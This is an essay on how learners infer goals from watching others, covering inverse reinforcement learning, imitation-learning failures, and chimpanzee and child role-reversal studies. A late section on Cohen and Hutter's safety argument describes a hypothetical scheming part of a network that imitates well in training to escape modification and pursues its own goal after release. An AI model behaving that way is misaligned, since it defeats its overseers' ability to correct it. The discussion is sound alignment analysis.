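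A serving learner also bargains the price down to 80 when it books a room for one of the guests it watched. When it is behind the counter and facing a stranger, it has no instructions until someone tells it whom it now serves.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make serving part of the problem from the start. Their cooperative game has a human, a robot and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. At each step, both players act and both receive the same reward,

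R(s, a_human, a_robot; θ)

Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates them as it watches the human act. In the coffee case, θ might be the drink the human wants, coffee or tea. Both players would earn a point when the human has that drink, but the robot would earn nothing by drinking the coffee itself.

Because the two players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behavior. In the 2023 talk, Russell adds that a robot unsure of the human's preferences has reason to act cautiously, follow requests and even let the human switch it off, because the human's decision gives it information.

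Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert works as though nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove by example that working this way isn't always the best way to teach. In their example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

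Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert who thinks only of the current step makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the human barely prefers one to the other. It makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.02 at the start, and both players end up about 4 better off. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

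They also tested this in a simulated navigation task, with a program as the demonstrator. The expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The teaching demonstrator visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching demonstrations.

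At the hotel, a receptionist who knows that a trainee is watching could turn off the computer for one guest and walk them up to a vacant room. This slows check-in, but it shows the trainee that following the routine isn't the goal.

However, the trainee has to recognise that it is being taught. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of strategies as if the two players could agree on them beforehand, though they acknowledge that nobody can program the human. Later work has mostly made the calculation easier. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced its complexity by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is rational. Most early studies allowed about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

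Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, address the problem of agreement more directly. Their two players start without a shared code and have to develop one over many rounds, while each of the human's actions also has to earn reward itself. They give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. The pair's long-run average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. But the guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, so it has little bearing on an untrained person with a new robot.

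### When each role has its own reward

The guest and the receptionist don't share a reward function, and what each does depends on what the other is likely to do. For example, a guest asks for 80 because receptionists at this hotel tend to give in. Theorists therefore usually assume the players are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. They then look for the rewards that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium.

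*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) describes all the payoffs that could explain two players' strategies. The only requirement is that each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's under that player's own payoffs, so even complete knowledge of the guest's reward would not narrow down the hotel's, which the receptionist pursues. To infer one from the other, the learner has to assume something about the game, for example that it is zero-sum (one side's gain is always the other's loss).

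That assumption fails for haggling when the guest walks out, though it looks reasonable because every unit the guest saves comes out of the hotel's profit. Suppose a learner has worked out the guest's gains and assumes that the two sides' gains always add up to 90, which is a zero-sum game apart from a constant. If the guest walks out, neither side gains anything, but the learner infers that the hotel gains 90 and would try to drive guests away when playing the hotel's role.

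Even without changing roles, a learner may know too little about the reward. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In one version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently. A learner that only sees both hunt stag can conclude that neither would gain by switching to hare alone, but it learns nothing about what happens when the partner hunts hare. One reward function that fits what it saw gives a hunter whose partner hunts hare 0 for hunting stag and −1 for also hunting hare. A learner with that function would hunt stag when its partner hunts hare and get 0, instead of the 1 it would get by hunting hare.

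If the players sometimes choose worse actions, the learner sees more of the game, but Freihaut and Ramponi show that it still recovers only an average:

Σ ν(b | s) × R(s, a, b)

Here a is the watched player's action, b is the partner's, and ν(b | s) is how often the partner chooses b. Suppose receptionists accept an offer of 80 three times out of four, and the guest leaves if they refuse. The offer is worth an average of 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 0 = 52.5 to the guest. A reward of 50 for acceptance and 60 for refusal has the same average. At a hotel where nobody accepts 80, a learner with the true reward pays 120 and gains 30, while a learner with the second reward keeps offering 80 because it expects 60 from a refusal. This is the same problem as the broken computer, with the receptionist's answer in place of the computer's result.

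Some extra assumptions help. In the stag hunt, both hunters have the same payoffs with the roles swapped. If their choices are also noisy by different, known amounts, the learner can work out that matching a stag hunter is worth about 3 more than not matching, and that matching a hare hunter is worth about 1 more. These differences are enough for it to choose well with any partner. Watching one role can reveal the other's reward when the roles are symmetric in this way, but a guest and a receptionist don't have that symmetry.

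For zero-sum games, Freihaut and Ramponi show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if it also splits into separate parts for each player's action. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives an exact condition for the reward to be unique when the payoffs follow a linear formula. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers both the players' rewards and how rational they are, instead of assuming that the learner already knows how rational they are. These results for competitive games don't apply directly to a hotel desk, where both sides want the guest to get a room.

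The equilibrium assumption can also be too strict. In an exact equilibrium, a player uses two actions only if they are equally good. If even one guest in a million pays 120 without haggling, the learner must conclude that haggling is worth nothing, although it could have been worth a great deal if no guest ever did so. Barbara and colleagues prove that, because of this jump, no finite record is always enough to find the set of payoffs that fit. The problem is manageable if the learner assumes that the players are only approximately in equilibrium, or that they use each of their actions reasonably often.

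People may also care about each other's gains. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by adding the other players' average reward, multiplied by an altruism level λ, to each player's own. For a guest facing a hotel owner, the reward becomes

(150 − P) + λ(P − 60)

If a guest values the hotel's money at λ times their own, raising the price by 1 changes the guest's utility by λ − 1, so every guest with λ below 1 prefers a lower price. Guests who bargain down to 80 could be spiteful, selfish or fairly generous. The learner can conclude only that they value the hotel's money less than their own.

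Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that a learner can separate people's own rewards from their altruism if it sees each person in two groups that differ enough in their effects. It can then determine each person's altruism level exactly and their own rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that people know each other's rewards and that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone else.

The researchers tested their method in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs. The learner then replaced one chef, with its altruism towards the remaining chef set to different levels. On a scale where 1 is the expected error of random guessing, the error in how well the remaining chef did was 0.025 when the learner had watched all three pairs and 0.33 when it had watched only one. An existing method had an error of 0.45 after watching one pair. As the researchers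 raised the altruism of the learner using that method, the other chef did no better and sometimes did worse, so a learner can be set to serve its partner and still fail to help because it is wrong about what the partner wants.

### Whom to serve

The cooperative game has one human, whose reward the learner tries to maximise. A receptionist has an employer, a guest at the counter and often a queue behind the guest, so "maximise the human's reward" doesn't specify whose reward is meant. Whether the learner asks for 120 or 80 depends on which person is chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that several people may have competing goals, but leave that case to future work.

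The learner could try to serve everyone by adding up their gains. The sum is a good reason to make a deal, because 90 is lost without one, but it doesn't help set the price. Giving one side more weight would settle the price, but the two sides would disagree about the weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also warns that combining many people's preferences can lead to unjust results when a majority wants to exclude others.

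Another option is to give each person their own agent. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. An agent can fail to do what its own principal wants, which is a problem of control, or the agents can work badly together, which is a problem of cooperation. If the guest's agent refuses to pay more than 80 and the hotel's agent refuses to accept less than 120, both are following their instructions, but the guest doesn't get a room.

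*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that an assistant should serve one person within limits. A good assistant respects other people's values and might refuse to harm them directly. The paper also separates learning how to assist from learning what each user wants. On this view, a learner at the desk can hold out for 120 on the hotel's behalf but shouldn't sell the guest a flooded room.

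This is probably closest to how people understand their jobs. An employer tells a new receptionist whom to serve, so the receptionist doesn't have to work it out from a month of watching. A learner with only the record might choose the wrong person, most likely the receptionist it watched. Receptionists also want to sit down, avoid difficult guests and go home on time, and these wishes affect what they do. A learner that served the receptionist might turn away the last guest of the evening so that the receptionist could leave early.

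## Copying actions without the knowledge behind them

A learner could avoid the question of whose goal to take on by copying what the receptionist does in each situation instead of inferring goals. If the copy is accurate enough, guests will get rooms even though the learner doesn't know why they want them. Many of the failures of such copies happen because the receptionist knew things that the record doesn't show, such as how to recover from a mistake or why one guest got a better room.

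### Small errors that grow

A cloned policy is trained only on situations that the expert's own actions produced. After its first mistake, such as entering the wrong departure date, it has no example of what to do next, so it will probably make another.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much worse an agent that copies an expert's actions can do than the expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the copy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. The copy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because it has T chances to make a first mistake, and each one can spoil up to T steps.

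In the worst case, a copy that errs 1% of the time gets every step after its first mistake wrong. On average, it then gets about 2 steps wrong in a 20-step check-in and about 7 in a 40-step one, nearly four times as many. A copy that could recover at once from each mistake would average only 0.2 and 0.4 wrong steps.

The best-known remedy is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the old and new examples. The extra loss is then roughly uTε, where u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. At a hotel desk, u is small for a wrong date and large for giving away the last room.

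Newer theory has changed how the square should be read. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner by −log π(a | s) for each expert action a and so punishes confident mistakes heavily. Developers pre-train language models with the same loss. With n demonstrations, the copy falls short of the expert by at most about

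8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The task's length, T, doesn't appear in the formula. If the only reward is one point for a settled guest, a longer check-in is no harder to copy. If every step earns a reward, R grows with T, so the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

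Ross and Bagnell's theorem is still true, because it takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead measure how often the copy departs from the expert at least once in an episode, and show that this depends on the number of demonstrations. In effect, the worst error rate and the worst consequences of an error can't occur together. Their result assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates, that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

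Rohatgi and Block (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no candidate policy matches the expert, any next-word training objective can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with sequence length. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who slips at random with probability η per step. To do as well as the expert would without slips, a learner needs a number of demonstrations that grows like 1/(1 − η)ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. With a 5% slip rate, only about one in eight 40-step demonstrations contains no slip. For 200-step demonstrations, the figure is about one in 29,000. The exponential growth disappears if the learner can ask the same unreliable expert what to do in situations the learner reaches itself.

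Robots have a further difficulty because they can never copy a joint angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when the expert and the copy are both smooth and deterministic, the copy's errors can grow exponentially, even in a system that damps small disturbances by itself. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning without practice, so inferring the goal isn't enough. Widely spread demonstrations avoid the problem, and more complex policies can reduce it.

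Most current robot policies use one such fix, called action chunking, in which the policy predicts a whole sequence of actions from one observation. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues compared policies on 90 simulated tasks. Those that chose one action at a time succeeded 68.9% of the time, those that used chunking 89.2%, and those that chose one action at a time from an out-of-date observation 94.0%. The delay helps partly because the older observation comes from before the policy had drifted so far. Chunking did better than delay on a second set of tasks, so this doesn't fully explain why chunking works. Still, it is odd for an agent that supposedly understands its task to do better with an old observation than with a current one.

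### Causal confusion

A copy can also predict the expert's actions very well for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a program that learns to drive from recordings of a person. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts a while, so in most frames where the driver is braking, the light is already on. The program learns to brake when it sees the light, and its predictions on the recordings are nearly perfect. On the road, the light comes on only after the program brakes, so the program has no cue to start braking. A program trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake by watching for pedestrians, and it drives well.

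An agent that only copies the hotel receptionist's actions might learn to reach for the bill whenever the printer is running. When it takes over as receptionist, it would wait for the printer to run, without knowing that the receptionist has to start it.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what the copy could see in five tasks: getting a weak car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. The comparison copies had the same network and demonstrations, but saw random noise or the ordinary screen. Both kinds predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the copies with the extra number predicted better but played worse. Across the tasks, copies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations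 to catch up or never caught up.

An earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, showed the same pattern. A model trained to copy an expert driver predicted the expert's actions better when it was given the car's recent path. But it drove only about half as far as a model without that information (145 against 269 on the distance measure) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Testing the two models on recordings of the expert would therefore have picked the worse driver.

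The remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then either try different subsets in the environment or ask the expert about situations where they lead to different actions. Tens of trial episodes were enough in the hill and hopping tasks. The method needs inputs that each describe one thing. It also needs information from outside the demonstrations because, as with ambiguous rewards, the demonstrations can't show which explanation is right when several fit them.

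Later remedies supply the missing information in other ways. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked. *CUPID* (2025) removes misleading demonstrations. In one test, a robot pulled books from a shelf, and the pull direction in the demonstrations tended to correlate with the background colour. Trained on the remaining demonstrations, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. *CofactVLA* (2026) compares what a robot does with an instruction to what it would do without one, to separate the effect of the instruction from that of a familiar scene.

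An experiment in *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the problem persists. A simulated robot had to enter a fixed seven-digit code on buttons that changed places, so it had to remember how many it had pressed. The researchers trained its network to estimate that number. The estimates became more accurate on the expert's recordings, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to estimate progress from expert runs, which its own runs didn't resemble. The researchers' solution is to show the policy only a few key moments, such as each button press, which look much the same whoever is acting. On real robots, this gave a success rate 70% higher than the best alternative.

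Large robot models that start from pre-trained vision and language networks have the same weakness. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that learned to pack fast-food orders from recorded episodes. Every episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one of them first. When the researchers varied the scene, the robots lost track of what they had already packed, even though they could make the necessary movements and had a clear instruction. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes robustness to irrelevant visual details as still unresolved for such models.

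### Hidden information and self-made evidence

Covering the dashboard helps because the road is still in view, but sometimes the watcher can't see the real reason for an action. Suppose the receptionist gives one guest in ten a better room because of a note in the booking system that the hotel lost their luggage last time, and then apologises for the luggage. A watcher in the lobby sees the upgrade and hears the apology, but never sees the note.

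A copy can match the frequencies by upgrading one guest in ten at random. Over a month it will give as many upgrades as the receptionist, but nine in ten will go to guests without a note. It will also apologise to those guests for losing their luggage, even though it wasn't lost, because an apology follows every upgrade in the record.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse this second error in *Shaking the foundations*. A model that predicts sequences uses everything so far as evidence about what it can't see. When the receptionist grants an upgrade, this is right:

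P(note | upgrade) = P(upgrade | note) × P(note) / P(upgrade) = 1 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 1

When the copy grants the upgrade by chance, its action says nothing about the note. The correct probability is

P(note | do(upgrade)) = P(note) = 0.1

The "do" marks an intervention, an action set from outside the process that normally produces it. A plain sequence model also applies the first formula to its own actions, so it assigns full probability to a note for which it has no evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

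Bad results don't always correct a copying agent's mistaken beliefs. In one example, an expert who knows which of five slot machines is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An agent that copies the expert without knowing which machine is best plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by three. But the agent also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplies those odds by six. Together, the two updates double the agent's odds on machine 3 after it loses there.

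Machine 1 was the best in three sample runs of 20 plays each. Of the three copies that did not treat their own plays as interventions, one chose machine 3 in 19 of its 20 plays and won five times, another mostly chose machine 2, and only the third found machine 1. The three copies that did treat their own plays as interventions tried more machines at first, and all of them ended up playing mostly machine 1.

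The remedy is to learn from the results of one's own actions and ignore the fact of having chosen them. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o its result, the update is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

To train a network to do this, Ortega and colleagues let the learner act while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done at each point. The learner's own action goes into the history, and the expert's answer is the training target. This resembles DAgger, but it addresses a different problem. More demonstrations and a bigger network could in principle make DAgger unnecessary, but they don't remove a self-delusion. Demonstrations alone generally can't provide the training signal. If the learner upgrades a guest the receptionist didn't upgrade, the record doesn't show what the receptionist would have done next, and a record of another upgraded guest comes from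 someone who had a note.

Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models, which continue text that includes their own earlier sentences. They imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees. When the customer asks again, the assistant says cheeseburgers.

A model that learns to play a receptionist from transcripts can copy the receptionist's confidence without the knowledge that justified it. The transcripts contain thousands of firm answers, such as "Your room will be ready at two", but not the screen the receptionist had just checked. The model therefore learns to talk like someone who has looked up the answer. If a developer then gives the model the role without access to that screen, a firm answer is still the most likely next line. Once the model has written that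 answer, its later lines will tend to fit a conversation with a receptionist who knows.

Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the conversation reveals the hidden fact, for instance if the guest mentions the luggage. Training on a model's own answers can also help. Sriraman and colleagues analyse one such method, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes and a teacher model assesses each step. But if the teacher can't see the booking system either, it can't supply the missing information. It could at most teach the student to check or to say that it lacks the information. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops a related idea for changed conditions, with an imitating agent that can stop partway through a task, much as a trainee might call the manager.

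### Whether a good copy needs the goal

Foster and colleagues' guarantee is the best support for the claim that an agent that copies well enough doesn't need to understand the goal. It holds for any reward function, so the learner will do nearly as well as the receptionist without having to find out whether the receptionist cares about guests or about the routine.

However, the guarantee covers only the hotel in the demonstrations, with the same equipment and with everything the receptionist relied on in view, so it doesn't cover an evening when the computer breaks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly notes that a robot's low error on demonstrations doesn't ensure success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover what the robot will meet. The claim is true if "good enough" means matching the receptionist on ordinary evenings. But nobody can demonstrate every breakdown,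 so it is hard to see how a learner could do what the receptionist would have done on any evening without something that works like the goal.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rely on this stronger kind of copy. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that gained such control and accepted extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Since an advanced imitator is by definition a good one, they conclude that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

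One objection is that an imitator which has grasped a goal might pursue it by means a human wouldn't use. David Krueger pointed out in 2019 that "achieve X" is often a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that settled on the simpler description could get a family into a room by evicting another guest. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, which include many people who visibly don't do whatever it takes to reach a goal. Their reply seems right for a learner with broad data, but weaker for one that has seen only a month of quiet evenings at one desk.

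Another objection is that a goal-seeking process could arise inside the imitator. A network must be able to plan to predict people who make plans, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that it could come to use this ability for goals other than those of the person it imitates. Cohen and Hutter answer that the network only needs to plan as people do, with a person's goals as input. Any plan it computes in the process also has no effect until something carries it out.

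The most elaborate version adapts an argument that Evan Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019 about other kinds of training. Suppose part of the network has its own goal and knows that it is in training. It imitates well so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter first reply that nothing in training would lead this part to believe that its choices affect a lasting outside world. Understanding the world well enough to predict people is different from modeling how one's own outputs change it.

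Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove the schemer. The network must contain a part that does the imitating, and during training the schemer's only useful contribution is to let that part's answer through. A constant "yes" would work as well as the schemer, so each update should push the schemer's parameters towards something more useful. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because the two parts might share parameters. It also concerns what training tends to produce, which is a question for experiments as much as for argument.

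Their main argument is stronger than these replies, but it is almost entirely about extinction. A faithful copy of a dishonest receptionist would steal from guests, and a copy that has picked up people's desire for money or power could do harm without killing everyone. The argument also covers only systems that imitate. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planners that learn from reward far more dangerous, and developers now routinely give language models reinforcement learning after pre-training, which can reward them for results that no person in the data ever achieved.

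## Experiments with children, apes and adults

Theorists can list the goals that fit what a learner has watched, but can't predict which ones a real learner will pick up. Psychologists have studied this mostly with subjects who can't explain their reasoning. They build an apparatus that takes two to operate, let a child or an ape practise one role, and then have the partners swap roles.

### Changing places at the food trays

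Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen (1992), in *Comprehension of role reversal in chimpanzees*, paired each of four chimpanzees with a human at an apparatus with four handles. Each handle brought a different pair of food trays within reach. One partner, the informant, could see which trays held food but couldn't reach them. The other, the operator, could pull a handle but couldn't see the food. If the operator chose correctly, both ate. Two chimpanzees started as informants and came up with their own gestures to show where the food was. The other two started as operators and learned to follow the human's pointing. Once a pair made almost no mistakes, the chimpanzee and the human swapped roles, and three of the four chimpanzees managed the new role immediately.

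Povinelli and colleagues discussed this as possible evidence of empathy, meaning an ability to take another individual's point of view. In a parallel study that year, four rhesus monkeys failed to perform the new role immediately after the swap, so apes seemed to have an ability that monkeys lacked.

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, was not convinced. If playing one part teaches an animal something about the other, it should learn a part faster when that part comes second than when it comes first, and nobody had shown this. The chimpanzees may have been good at both parts before the experiment began, because they had learned to work the handles in earlier training, and they saw people point, and pointed themselves, in their daily lives at the laboratory.

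Rhesus monkeys don't normally point, so their failure fits this explanation too. Another group tested Scarlet, a rhesus monkey that did point, and she did no better after swapping roles than other monkeys had. This is weak evidence against Heyes's explanation, since she was only one monkey and may have pointed less than the average chimpanzee.

It also matters how soon after the change the researchers measure success. In an experiment from 1990, four chimpanzees could take directions either from a trainer who had just hidden some food or from one who had been out of the room. Two of them quickly learned to prefer the first trainer. Then a third person hid the food while both trainers stayed in the room, one of them with a paper bag over his head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees did about as well as before, but Heyes points out that they were only guessing at the start. They had probably learned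 a new rule about paper bags during the trials, so their overall score doesn't show that they understood who had seen the food. To find out what a learner brings from an old situation, researchers have to look at its first few attempts in the new one. This objection applies less to the three chimpanzees that coped at once in 1992.

Heyes also proposed a test that a chimpanzee could pass only by using what it had learned from wearing goggles itself. The chimpanzee first tries on two pairs, one see-through and one opaque, which differ on the outside only in the colour of their rims. Later, two trainers each wear one pair while someone hides food, and then each points to a container. The experimenters don't consistently reward either choice, so the chimpanzee can't learn the answer during the test. It passes if it prefers the trainer who wore the see-through goggles.

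Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2019, with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned up close that it was opaque, and others that they could see through it. The two groups expected different behavior from a person standing behind it. This is good evidence that apes can apply their own experience to someone else's position, at least when judging what that person can see.

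### What children keep from the first role

Infants start to swap roles before they can say much. In *Role reversal imitation and language in typically developing infants and children with autism*, Carpenter, Tomasello and Striano (2005) looked for three types of reversal. In a self-self reversal, the adult does something to her own body, such as patting her head, and the child does the same to his own. In an other-other reversal, the adult does something to the child, such as tickling his arm, and the child does it back to her. A child who copied only what happened to the arm would tickle his own. The third type involves an object, as when one person holds a toy steady while the other puts something on it, and then they change places.

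Many infants at both 12 and 18 months made the two bodily reversals, but the younger ones had more difficulty with objects. Children with autism showed little sign of any of the three. Among the 18-month-olds and the children with autism, those who reversed roles more also tended to have more advanced language. A connection is plausible because a child who hears an adult say "I" and "you" has to swap the words to use them correctly. But the correlation doesn't show which ability helps the other, or whether both depend on something else.

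Tomasello and Carpenter found no such reversals in three young, human-raised chimpanzees. Still, holding a toy steady isn't hard, and an infant might manage it without having played the other part first.

Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees*, made the comparison that Heyes had asked for. They gave children of 3 and 5 and chimpanzees two tasks, each with two different parts. Some subjects learned a part with no previous experience, and others after playing the opposite part with a different partner. The children did better if they had played the opposite part before. The chimpanzees didn't reliably benefit from having done so, though they could do the tasks together, which no experiment had shown before for tasks with two different parts.

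Fletcher and colleagues suggest that children form a "birds-eye-view" of the activity. On this account, a child remembers a scene with two roles, either of which the child could play, while a chimpanzee remembers its own movements and treats the partner more like part of the apparatus. The idea is part of a larger theory, presented in *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005), that humans differ from other species mainly in their ability to take part in activities with shared goals and intentions. In *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality*, Tomasello (2020) concludes that other apes don't understand themselves as playing roles at all, and mentions a somewhat similar finding with adults by Gillespie and Richardson. Kovač and colleagues have since repeated the Fletcher design with artificial agents.

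The evidence on chimpanzees is weaker than this theory requires. They learned the second part about 50% faster after playing the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gain could be chance, or it could be real and the sample too small to confirm it. The result therefore doesn't support Tomasello's claim that chimpanzees learned nothing about the second part from playing the first. A significant result for children and a non-significant one for chimpanzees also don't by themselves show that the species differ. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, is more careful and allows that the task may have been too complex for chimpanzees to learn one part by playing the other.

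Some of the children's gain could also come simply from familiarity with the apparatus. Children who had played one part had already watched it work and seen where the reward came out, while the comparison group had not. A better test would give both groups the same experience with the apparatus but give only one group a partner.

### Ten chimpanzees and a see-saw

Warren, McEwen and Call (2025) ran a test of this kind with ten chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo, described in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* A grape lay on the low side of a small wooden see-saw. When the see-saw tipped the other way, the grape rolled into a groove that held a strip of paper, and the chimpanzee could pull the paper to get the grape.

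Each chimpanzee had 100 learning trials, in which it only had to pull the paper. For five of the chimpanzees, the experimenter faced the animal and tipped the see-saw by hand. For the other five, she turned away and secretly released a string, so that a weighted lever fell on the see-saw and tipped it. Both groups therefore saw the apparatus do the same thing equally often. After these trials, the experimenter opened a panel at the side, put out a grape and sat still for a minute. To get the grape, a chimpanzee could go round to the side, press the see-saw down and come back to pull the paper.

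In each group, three of the five chimpanzees got the grape at least once in their 12 trials, and the overall success rates didn't differ significantly. The partnered group succeeded 13 times, 12 of them by pressing the see-saw down as the experimenter had. The other group succeeded nine times, but never by pressing the see-saw down. They mostly used the strip of paper as a lever, and one chimpanzee used a stick.

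Warren and colleagues found a highly significant difference in method when they compared successful trials. But all 12 presses came from two animals, Velu and Frek, who made six each. If those two were going to press the see-saw regardless of what they had watched, a random split into two groups of five would still put both in the partnered group two times in nine. Warren and colleagues say that differences between individuals could explain the result. The experimenter's hand may also have just drawn the animals' attention to the right spot.

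The chimpanzees with the paper lever reached the right result without copying anyone, but Velu and Frek showed stronger signs of understanding the purpose. A chimpanzee that was only trying to pull the paper, as it had 100 times before, could tip the see-saw by accident. The chimpanzees with the paper lever succeeded now and then, whereas Velu and Frek tended to repeat their success once they had found it. Velu and Frek also had to leave the paper alone and walk to another place first, which suggests a plan. So whether a learner copies a method or finds its own doesn't reliably show whether it has understood the goal.

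Warren and colleagues also counted gestures and sounds directed at the experimenter, to see whether chimpanzees that had worked with her would ask her to do her part. The two groups communicated about equally. When the side panel was closed again, the partnered group communicated about 39% more than the other group, but this difference wasn't significant either. With the panel open, the chimpanzees communicated more after they had pulled the paper too early, when the experimenter could no longer help by tipping the see-saw.

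### Knowing the partner's part and sharing the partner's goal

In all of these tasks, the subject gets food in either position, so a chimpanzee that changes places with a human still wants the same food. We can learn from its success what it knows about its partner's actions, but very little about whose goal it has taken on, because a subject would pull the same handle whether it wanted food for itself, for its partner or for both.

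Observers of wild chimpanzees face the same problem. Christophe Boesch has described some of the chimpanzees in a group hunting a monkey as chasers, blockers and ambushers, which would mean they have roles in a joint effort. Tomasello argues that each hunter may only be adjusting to where the others are while trying to catch the monkey for itself, since whoever catches it gets the most meat. Both accounts predict that the hunters will surround the monkey.

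To tell goals from skill, experimenters have to make the partners' interests diverge. In one study Tomasello describes, pairs of 3-year-olds worked together for rewards, but one child unexpectedly got hers halfway through. Most of the children who got their rewards early kept working until their partners had rewards too. They helped more often than children whose partners asked for help outside any joint task, so general kindness doesn't fully explain their behaviour. In a similar study with chimpanzees, the one that got its food first almost always took it and left. The children's behaviour is evidence about a goal, because they could have used the same skill to get their own reward and leave. The goal itself is still uncertain. They may have wanted the partner to have the reward, or they may have felt that people ought to finish what they start.

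An adult can also stop playing for no apparent reason. In a 2006 study by Felix Warneken and colleagues, 18-month-old infants tried to bring the adult back, while chimpanzees ignored the adult and tried to solve the problem alone. In a later study, infants tried to bring their partner back even when they could have played the game alone. The contrast between infants and apes has since become less clear. Tomasello cites studies in which bonobos prodded a human to continue, though they didn't prod each other. The chimpanzees in Edinburgh also gestured to the experimenter when she stopped.

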